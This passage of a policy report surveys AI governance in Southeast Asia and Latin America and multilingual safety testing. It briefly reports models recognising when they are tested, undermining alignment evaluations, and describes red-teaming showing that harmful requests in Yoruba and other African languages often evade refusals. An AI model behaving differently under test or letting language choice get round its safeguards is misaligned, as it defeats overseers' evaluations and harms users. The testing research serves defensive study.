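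Singapore addresses some of the same issues with advice and free tools. It published the second edition of its model governance framework in 2020 and added a framework for generative AI in 2024. Its Cyber Security Agency has published non-prescriptive guidelines on securing AI systems. IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, a group of more than 150 organisations. With industry partners, IMDA also built Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that runs benchmarks and automated red teaming on language models and reports the results in terms a manager can follow.

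Singapore can update its advice as quickly as the technology changes, and the advice gives companies a practical way to test their products. But a company that doesn't want to test can ignore it. Vietnam's law removes that choice, though it needs officials who can tell a good test report from a bad one. Kashyap accepts that companies may need time to comply, but wants decisions made during the transition about which records banks, hospitals and ministries keep, what their suppliers disclose, and who responds when a model fails.

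Lobbying is a rough measure of which approach companies take more seriously. Two days before Vietnam's law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. The ASEAN Guide is voluntary, so companies have no need to ask for a moratorium on it.

Neither country's approach does much to address the risks of frontier AI, for example by testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Kashyap says laws like Vietnam's aim to reduce the risk that AI makes bad decisions about people, such as in a bank or hospital.

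### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia proposed a regional AI safety body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, at the same Bangkok meeting in January 2025. *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025), a commentary from the think tank ISIS Malaysia, lists the network's initial aims as safety research, responsible adoption and common standards. Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and made the network one of its priority economic projects. ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on it in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) lists ten states backing it, every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, which had just joined.

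The network's mandate is mostly coordination. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists its functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards. None of these would let it require a test or delay a release. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, a Malaysian government statement, also mentions expected partnerships with companies, universities and foreign governments. US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network expected launch 2026* describes plans for a permanent secretariat directed by a governing council of senior ASEAN officials.

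The leaders left their ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it. In January 2026 the ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). No budget figure appears to be public.

The timetable has also slipped. In his August 2025 *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, Kao (2025) looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026. In Shanghai in July 2026, he described the network in almost the same words but now expected it to be established "within this year". By early December, there was no clear public sign that this had happened.

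As ASEAN chair in 2026, the Philippines planned a leaders' declaration on AI for small businesses. Singapore takes over in 2027. It will build on this work with shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). A secretariat with its own staff and money could keep working on safety whatever the chair preferred, so the lack of a known budget worries me more than the delay.

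The network also has little to connect so far. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the international network of safety institutes, and countries that don't run tests have no results to share. There is at least some demand for a regional body. *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (Phar and Li, 2026) argues that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would manage crises between the two powers but would not protect Southeast Asia from the collateral damage of frontier AI.

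### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's research meetings have the narrower purpose of agreeing on which technical problems safety researchers should work on. The first took place on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the resulting document, told Euronews (2025) that the summit had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety.

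According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight scientists drafted the document: three from American universities, two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, two from the Canadian institute Mila and one from Singapore. They based the draft on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by committee member Yoshua Bengio, and on research agendas from companies, governments and academics. All the participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person. After several rounds of comments, the writers settled on the points with broad support. This is an efficient way to reach agreement, but it gives a lot of influence to the eight people who wrote the first draft.

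They sorted the research into three areas:

| Area | Main question | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | How likely and how severe is the harm? | Audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of AI's effects on society |
| Development | How can developers build a system that behaves as intended? | Defining the intended behaviour, training for it, verifying the result |
| Control | How can people monitor a system in use and step in? | Monitoring of single systems and of AI across society, preparation for harm |

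Much of the detail concerns outside testing, which Song and colleagues want to be "double-blind". Evaluators would have no direct access to a model's parameters, to protect the developer's secrets, and the developer would not know exactly which tests they run, so that it is harder to train a model to pass.

The most politically important idea is probably the "area of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share without giving up much. The standard example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. Similarly, a country that discovers a new AI system could help criminals worldwide may want to warn its rivals. Song and colleagues add that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

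### The second meeting

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, updated the document and expanded the group behind it:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries present | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members | 8 | 14 |
| Committee members at Chinese institutions | 2 | 5 |
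| Large Chinese technology companies among contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| Research areas | 3 | 4 |
| Separate report on AI agents | No | Yes |

The fourth area is societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. It was a subheading under control in 2025, but the writers gave it more weight because of a year of growing incidents. The report on agents lists ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it, and compares how jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU approach each one.

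Bengio and colleagues are much more worried than ASEAN's drafters were in January 2025. Several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models could help with biological weapons, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. The evaluator Apollo Research tested one Claude model and concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

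The Consensus also concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More research will not supply those incentives, and the paper excludes policy research from its scope.

It is hard to tell whether either document has changed what anyone funds. The clearest sign of possible influence is in Singapore's own diplomacy. Shared incident reporting is a recurring priority in the 2026 text, and on 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for it at an online leaders' meeting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). But incident reporting has many supporters, including the head of the OECD, so Wong could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

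### Why both sides came to Singapore

The narrow scope made it easier to attend. A Chinese professor and an American engineer can agree that tests for dangerous capabilities need improvement without agreeing on export controls or on who should regulate whom. The 2025 participants also contributed as individuals, so they did not commit their employers or governments to anything. No US federal agency appears on either list of contributors, which suggests that Singapore has been better at attracting American researchers than American officials.

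Singapore also has good relations with both the United States and China, and no frontier developer to protect. The secretariat for the second meeting came from IMDA, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Sharing the work in this way probably made it harder for either side to see the event as the other's project. There was also a need for such meetings, because China is outside the international network of safety institutes.

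Other small countries would struggle to copy this. IMDA has officials who can help write a technical document with leading scientists, and Singapore can afford to host those scientists every year, which very few of its neighbours could do. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech at the International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety 2026*, called hosting the dialogue an honour and a privilege.

### Convening and representing

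Critics can reasonably object that Singapore is too rich and too close to the leading laboratories to speak for Southeast Asia. The contributor lists support this objection. In 2025 the list named no institution from any other Southeast Asian country. In 2026 it included India's IT ministry and a regional organisation called AI Safety Asia, but no government body or university from the rest of ASEAN. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, had a seat on the 2026 committee. IMDA's job includes promoting the technology industry, and its *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* describes a meeting that same week between ASEAN's digital ministers, the US government, Amazon and Google.

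The choice of topics also gives the objection some support. Bengio and colleagues translate their priorities into seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety and loss of control. The concerns that Malaysia's minister raised in New Delhi included child safety and scams, but none of the seven areas is devoted to scams.

The reply is that a host does not have to represent anyone. The Consensus is a scientific document and does not claim to speak for ASEAN. It is valuable mainly because it got people from rival countries to agree, and including an official from Laos, for example, would not have made that easier. Southeast Asia benefits from better safety research even if no Indonesian helped choose the topics. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)* also calls the 2025 text a living document, open to comments from researchers everywhere.

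This is a good defence of the meetings, but it justifies the word "global" in the title less well. Research priorities influence who gets funding, and people who test models in Thai or Vietnamese might have chosen different ones. Singapore could easily find and invite such people, since ASEAN's own guide describes teams in Thailand and Vietnam that have built language models.

The defence also doesn't cover how Singapore later uses its reputation. On 26 September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports Balakrishnan's view that it is too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could still set safeguards and standards. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) adds that he wants common rules and testing standards.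 A convention would also apply to Singapore's neighbours, so their agreement would then matter.

As ASEAN's chair in 2027, Singapore could put the convention or the incident-reporting pilot before the digital ministers, and the ten other governments would have to say whether they wanted it. The plans Singapore announced in June, before it made either proposal, were about AI adoption and data flows.

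## Latin America: regional declarations and Brazil's diplomacy

No organisation leads AI policy in Latin America as ASEAN does in Southeast Asia. Latin American governments rely on summits of ministers, with a different host each time, and four of these summits have produced declarations on AI since October 2023. Brazil, the region's largest country, attended at least the first two. Its more ambitious projects are a national AI bill, which has been in Congress since 2023, and a statement on AI governance that the BRICS group of emerging economies adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025.

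| Declaration | Host | Countries | Main addition | Work plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Santiago, October 2023 | Chile | 20 | A working group to prepare a regional AI council | None |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | Colombia | 17 | Exchange of good practices | None |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | Uruguay | 15 or 20, depending on the source | Annual summits and a permanent working group | Roadmap for 2024–2025 |
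| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | Dominican Republic | More than 20 | Tools against disinformation | Roadmap for 2026–2027 |

### Santiago

Chile's science ministry convened the first summit on 23 and 24 October 2023, about a week before the one at Bletchley Park. Twenty countries signed its declaration, according to *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a page from InvestChile, the government's investment agency. UNESCO and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, provided money and technical help.

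The *Declaración de Santiago* (Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, 2023) is mostly about human rights, work, privacy, democracy and inequality. Ministers complained that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in the global governance of technology and agreed to examine whether they needed new laws. Their only institutional decision was to set up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region.

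Unusually for a diplomatic text, the declaration has footnotes, and two of them credit a declaration that Latin American AI researchers issued in Montevideo that March. One supports a demand that people in the region take part in research and development, rather than just supply raw data and low-value manual annotation. The other supports a passage about respecting cultural differences and not deepening inequality. These footnotes are clear evidence of academic influence, but both passages are in the preamble, and no footnote links the researchers to any of the decisions.

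The ministers' text also seems to draw on another source without a footnote. In August 2023 CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, hosted the launch of the Latin American AI Index, which compares countries' readiness for AI. Diario Digital (2023) reported that speakers there talked about more productive, inclusive and sustainable development, and about the need for reflection, strategic vision, regulation and regional coordination. Ten weeks later the ministers used both lists in the same order, with small additions.

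The Santiago and Montevideo declarations do not mention the index, and both recommend UNESCO's own method for assessing a country's readiness.

### Cartagena and Montevideo

Colombia's ICT ministry (MinTIC) held the next meeting in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. CAF (2024) counted 300 guests, including 22 ministers. The agenda, in MinTIC's *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, lists OpenAI's policy director for Latin America and an official of the US Chamber of Commerce among the speakers. It also sets aside 15 minutes for adopting the declaration, so the negotiations must have taken place earlier.

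Seven of the ten points on AI ecosystems and education in the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe, 2024) involve sharing good practices. The most specific point is about how to build advanced general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese. On governance, the 17 governments wanted to coordinate their positions in international forums and asked that any global framework help close gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. They left the work plan to the Montevideo summit eight weeks later.

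Uruguay organised that summit with UNESCO and CAF on 3 and 4 October 2024. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reports 20 participating countries, while the OECD database entry *Declaración de Santiago* lists 15. Argentina, which had signed in Cartagena, is not among the 15.

In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades sobre la Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial, 2024), governments approved the region's first AI roadmap. It lists planned products and activities in five priority areas: governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. The ministers also made the working group permanent, moved its leadership from Chile to Uruguay, and decided to meet every year. The declaration praises the working group, which was created in Santiago, but without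 explanation no longer mentions the intergovernmental council that the group was supposed to prepare.

### Santo Domingo

The next annual summit took place 20 months later, on 25 and 26 June 2026. According to OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), the new roadmap keeps the same five areas and gives governments 12 months to carry it out. They plan to produce:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI
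- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation
- an open online course on gender and AI
- a regional standard for data infrastructure
- studies and workshops on infrastructure and data sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out uses of data

The playbook is the closest thing to a safety tool in the four declarations, because it is meant to set out what officials should do when something goes wrong. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), a SciDev.Net report, adds that the specialist group will include academics. It also quotes two academics who did not attend. One of them, Luciana Benotti of the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, pointed out that nobody has a mathematical way to separate true from false output by generative models, which limits what any playbook can do. She also wanted regional coordination on the exploitation of workers.

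Federico Lecumberry of Uruguay's University of the Republic welcomed the disinformation group but objected that the word "sovereignty" is missing. By sovereignty he meant using knowledge that the region produces for itself. The Montevideo declaration had presented the first roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty", so the governments seem to have retreated on this point.

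### UNESCO and CAF as secretariat

UNESCO and CAF have supported the process from the start. They helped pay for the Santiago meeting, assisted the working group and offered to act as its technical secretariat. The Montevideo declaration also recommends UNESCO's readiness assessment and CAF's guide to designing AI policy. This support is a big help to small ministries and gives the process some continuity, which the AI summit series lacks.

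The region's agenda looks a lot like UNESCO's. Ministers in Santiago took their list of principles from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and their planned council would have worked within its framework. UNESCO adopted the recommendation in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It includes safety and human oversight as principles, but it was not designed for testing whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid. The region's governments might well have focused on discrimination and disinformation even without UNESCO's influence, since they already face these problems.

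Universities and civil society groups had a smaller part in the ministers' process, but thirty of them prepared a regional position for the UN dialogue, partly in Santo Domingo. In it, Globethics (2026) and the other organisations cite the declarations from Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo as a foundation but omit the one from Cartagena.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has tried to write binding rules. A commission of jurists, including several law professors, prepared the first draft, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it as bill PL 2338/2023. The Senate then added parts of seven other bills, including one that the Chamber of Deputies had already passed, according to Correio Braziliense (2025).

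| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | Pacheco introduces the jurists' draft |
| 5 December 2024 | A Senate committee approves a revised text |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate passes it |
| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends it to the Chamber of Deputies |
| May to September 2025 | A special committee of the Chamber holds 12 public hearings |
| June 2026 | The Chamber's president rules out an immediate vote |
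| July 2026 | Congress puts off the vote until after the October elections |
| November 2026 | The bill is still in the Chamber |

The Senate kept the basic design of the jurists' draft. *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide by the industry federation FIEMG, covers the bill's chapters on people's rights, risk categories and the governance of AI systems. Brasil de Fato (2024) explains that a system's risk level depends on an assessment of how it affects human life and fundamental rights, and that each level has its own rules. Grupo de Diarios América's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*, an article from the newspaper O Globo, describes some of the duties. Companies would have to run safety tests on high-risk systems and act against discrimination. Public bodies would have to explain decisions that involve AI and let citizens request human review.

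The most disputed passages, on disinformation, required AI systems to respect the integrity of information. Government and opposition senators could not agree on them, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages to get the bill through committee without a recorded vote, Brasil de Fato reported at the time. By then the text had many authors and nearly 200 proposed amendments, so it is hard to call this a defeat for the jurists in particular. But it does show how much easier it is to agree on disinformation in a declaration than in a bill. Eighteen months later, the most concrete results of the Santo Domingo summit were on disinformation.

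The bill's copyright provisions are also contested. They would make AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). At a Senate debate in August 2026, experts and officials wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). Publishers and artists are well organised and have clear demands, which helps them influence legislators.

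The Chamber's consultation was more open than India's. Its committee held public hearings, so an NGO, Data Privacy Brasil (2025), could sort the contributions by topic and publish the result. Outsiders could not do this for the closed meetings in Chennai. The committee also held a seminar in Fortaleza, in the north-east, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarized for the deputies in *Informação Técnica*.

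Despite all this consultation, the Chamber has not voted on the bill. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that the rapporteur's report was unfinished and that a vote would depend on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). The condition makes sense because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. By October, 37 other proposals were attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The government has added a companion bill to create the national system of AI regulators. An opinion piece in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to give companies predictability could instead reduce it.

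A rival bill, PL 2668/2025, passed the Chamber's communication committee in August 2026 and still has to pass three more committees. According to O Globo, it provides for regular audits and impact assessments for high-risk systems, and up to eight years in prison for people who use unlabelled AI content in crimes such as fraud or election manipulation. The data protection authority would set the criteria for the audits, but a company could have its own specialists carry them out, which is a serious weakness if the aim is independent evaluation.

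O Globo also reports that government bodies and experts in Brazil discuss existential risk and loss of control over AI agents, but give more weight to disinformation, manipulated images of children, discrimination and jobs. The electoral court has moved faster than Congress. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) says companies had to adapt at once to the court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign.

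On 3 December, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and pass the 2027 budget (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). That schedule leaves little room for a long and disputed bill.

### The BRICS statement

Abroad, Brazil used its turn as chair of BRICS to promote cooperation on AI governance. The group began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and later admitted South Africa and then others, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. On 6 July 2025, its leaders adopted a Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Rio. They called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance, respect for each country's sovereignty and laws, and better access to the technology for developing countries, with help to build capacity. They were much less specific about risk, but agreed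 that governance should reduce AI's potential risks and protect personal data. The statement is not binding, so it does not require developers to test their models.

The UN's next steps matched two of these demands. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador later helped to lead, and put capacity-building on the dialogue's agenda. BRICS probably had less influence on these decisions than the timing suggests. Governments had already promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, and negotiations were well under way when the BRICS leaders met in Rio. Support from China, India and Brazil may still have helped the plan advance.

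The push for sovereignty has been more clearly successful, though outside the UN. The preamble of the New Delhi declaration, from a meeting that another BRICS member hosted seven months later, includes respect for national sovereignty. But supporters of sovereignty want very different things. Lecumberry wants the region to have its own researchers and models. For some BRICS governments, sovereignty also means that foreigners should not criticise how they use AI on their own citizens. A statement acceptable to both will therefore contain little about surveillance.

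### Declarations and results

An obvious criticism is that governments keep signing declarations instead of acting. Between July and November 2024 alone, the region produced four on AI or digital policy. Two were the Cartagena and Montevideo declarations, in which ministers wrote that they wanted to avoid duplicating efforts. In a third, the Latin American Parliament warned about autonomous weapons and called for every country to have its own AI rules (Parlatino, 2024). A separate ministerial conference then adopted CEPAL's *Declaración de Santiago* (2024), which has the same short name as the text from the year before.

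The promises themselves give a mixed picture:

| Promise | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| An intergovernmental AI council (Santiago) | Gone from the Montevideo text a year later |
| A regional working group (Santiago) | Exists, and two later summits each declared it permanent |
| Annual summits (Montevideo) | One further summit in 26 months, which again declared the summits annual |
| Roadmap for 2024–2025 (Montevideo) | Ministers credit it with progress on regional policy instruments |
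| Disinformation group and playbook (Santo Domingo) | Agreed in June 2026, with 12 months to deliver |

Neither the Santiago nor the Montevideo declaration specifies a funding amount. The Montevideo text mentions an offer of financial help from UNESCO and CAF but not how much. Omitting the amount is less misleading than the $60 billion figure given for Africa's fund. Latin America has founded no institutions for frontier AI, and it still has no member in the international network of safety institutes.

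The declarations did produce a working group with a secretariat, a small but real institution that has outlasted its first host. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that what matters is how many countries turn the commitments into policy, not how many documents they produce. That test is fair but hard to apply. Brazil's law, if it passes, would look like the biggest success, but the bill is older than the declarations. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows that senators were already handling it in August 2023, two months before the ministers first met in Santiago.

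## Testing AI models in local languages

Most of what governments outside the major AI powers have asked for, such as a greater say in AI governance, is hard to measure. But researchers can give a model the same dangerous request in English and in a language such as Hausa and compare the answers, and since 2024 several groups have done this at scale. They usually find a gap between languages, though its size varies greatly between models and much of it comes from models failing to understand the request.

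Companies have also found this demand easier to accept than most. In September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi language pledge, Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation joined a coalition on neglected languages, according to Pollard's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026).

### Why safety varies with language

A language model learns mainly from text, much of it from the web. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that AI developers worldwide use, are in an African language, according to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026). Developers then train the model largely in English to refuse harmful requests, assuming that the refusals will carry over to other languages.

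AI models' refusals of harmful requests carry over poorly from English to some African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines the internal signal that accompanies refusals in English in several models. For most combinations of model and language (Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili), a harmful request produced less than 10% of that signal. The models seemed to encode what the request was about without linking it to their safety training.

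*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports tests of older models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Models that refused up to 69% of harmful prompts in English refused as few as 0% in Yoruba, mostly because they didn't understand the prompts, and their replies were often useless. Such a model would score fairly well on a test that counts only harmful answers, and its score could get worse as its Yoruba improved.

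Tests of this size usually rely on a second language model to grade the answers, and the grader can have the same weakness as the model being tested. In *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven African languages, native speakers checked 1,500 answers that GPT-4.1 had graded. GPT-4.1's grades matched the speakers' majority judgment on 80% of the Swahili answers but only 57% of the Amharic ones. Amharic has its own script, which current models process less efficiently than the Latin alphabet.

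Automated graders also make mistakes in languages with plenty of text. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that human and automated graders disagreed most in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers. Across all the languages, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. The automated grader often judged these answers acceptable because of the warning.

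A translated test can also contain the wrong questions. Akinode and colleagues translated 100 harmful requests from an English benchmark, then made a second version with African names, places and institutions. For example, a request about cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national school exams. In Swahili, GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answers to the first version and 11 to the second. The second version was also more detailed, which may explain part of the difference. But the number of harmful answers also rose in English, from one to seven, so a ministry in Nairobi has a reason to test local content even if all its staff work in English.

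Rodolfo Corona, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also warned at a pre-summit event in New Delhi in December 2025 that a benchmark becomes less reliable when it moves from a country in the global north to one in the south, Asianet Newsable reported.

### Singapore's challenge and the joint test

In November and December 2024, Singapore's IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a red teaming challenge for Asia and the Pacific. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes the aim as understanding how models perform across the region's languages and cultures.

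The participants were the main strength of this design, since people who live near an ethnic minority may recognize slurs against it that a tester in California might miss. But the challenge covered only bias, so a government can't use its results to judge whether a model will help someone commit a crime.

The international network of safety institutes jointly tested AI models in multiple languages and published the results in 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the test, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. Every other member except the United States took part.

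The testers chose two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's rules). The full English set had 699 prompts. The institutes translated all or part of it into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations.

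Vij and colleagues report results for two models without naming them. Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers from at least one model were acceptable. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

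These figures come from a single run, with few graders and models that developers have long since replaced. The lessons about method remain more useful. Canada's team translated its prompts for Hong Kong, but graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and by the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test for misuse turned out to be invalid there. A test therefore has to be designed for a specific place as well as a language, and a Swahili test written for Kenya may need changes before Tanzania can use it.

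The exercise also gave Kenya a practical role in the network. India, where most Telugu speakers live, is not a member and did not take part.

### Studies of Indian and African languages

Academic studies in 2026 covered more languages and more models. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. The prompts covered subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and a quarter of them were harmless controls. GPT-4o labelled all 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

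GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of the answers unsafe. The rate was close to half for two small, old models from Qwen and Mistral. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasized consistency between languages more than the gap from English. They found that all versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

The measure is very strict, so the low figure is less alarming than it sounds. If each of the 12 versions independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A model that refuses a prompt in Tamil and answers it harmlessly in Hindi also counts as inconsistent. The figure is still good evidence that a test in Hindi cannot replace one in Odia, but it does not mean that nine in ten answers are dangerous.

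Akinode and colleagues compared African languages with English directly. They used 986 prompts per language, including harmless ones and some that mix two languages. Their main comparison covers 16 models, six African languages and 543 harmful prompts in each. They sorted the answers into harmful answers, refusals and off-target answers, where the model neither helped nor refused:

| Answer | English | African languages |
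| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refusal | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Off-target | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, the models refused much less often in African languages, but off-target answers replaced almost all of the lost refusals. Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 13.9% of the prompts in English and 32.6% in African languages, while Grok 4's rate fell from 23.1% to 9.0%.

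### From percentages to numbers of answers

A gap of a few percentage points can look negligible until someone multiplies it by the number of requests. For part of their study, Akinode and colleagues had people in Nigeria write 343 harmful requests about local matters, which native speakers then translated and adapted. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 9.3% of them in English and 16.3% in Yoruba, or 32 and 56 requests. For a million risky requests in each language, the expected numbers are:

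- English: 1,000,000 × 0.093 = 93,000 harmful answers
- Yoruba: 1,000,000 × 0.163 = 163,000 harmful answers

The Yoruba speakers would get 70,000 more, an increase of about 75%. This calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them are shaky:

- Real requests resemble the 343 in the test. They probably don't, because the researchers had removed requests that GPT-5.2 refused easily. The true rates are likely to be lower in both languages.
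- The sample is large enough. With 343 prompts, chance alone could put the true difference anywhere between roughly 20,000 and 120,000.
- The automated grader is right. In the sample that native speakers checked, it agreed with them on 77.5% of GPT-5.2's Yoruba answers, so its mistakes could outweigh the gap.
- The product has no extra filters. The researchers tested the model directly, and a company may screen requests before they reach it.

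The choice of model and prompts matters even more. These are the expected harmful answers per million requests for three combinations from the same study:

| Model and prompts | English | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, 343 locally written prompts | 93,000 | 163,000 |
| GPT-5.2, 100 translated prompts | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 343 locally written prompts | 198,000 | 105,000 |

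Claude Opus 4.8 did better in Yoruba than in English. It also refused more often in Yoruba (77% of the time, against 70%), so a failure to understand the requests does not explain the result. Given these figures, buyers in Ibadan and London could sensibly choose different models. This seems a better argument for local testing than the small average gap.

### How to build a local test

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu.

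1. Choosing the harms. The team started from an existing benchmark and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then met two experts on AI governance in Africa and used their work, including an article published by Research ICT Africa, to expand the list to ten categories.

2. Writing the prompts. For each country the team produced about 500 scenarios, and for each scenario two harmless requests and two harmful ones. The harmless ones are necessary because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Grok 3 wrote the first versions in English, partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects. Three people from each country judged whether the scenarios were realistic, and reviewers corrected the machine translations.

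3. Grading. Three native speakers labelled every prompt as safe or unsafe. Somebody, or more often a language model, then has to grade the answers. The grader needs a separate label for answers that miss the point, or else incomprehension will look like caution.

4. Checking the graders. Several people label the same items, and the researchers measure how often they agree with one another and with the automated grader.

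Having a model write the scenarios is quick and spares people some exposure to unpleasant material. But a model trained on little text from a country will probably miss harms that residents know well. Akinode and colleagues had people write the requests first, which is slower but seems better suited to finding those harms.

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead, because two graders who both label most answers "refusal" will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

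κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

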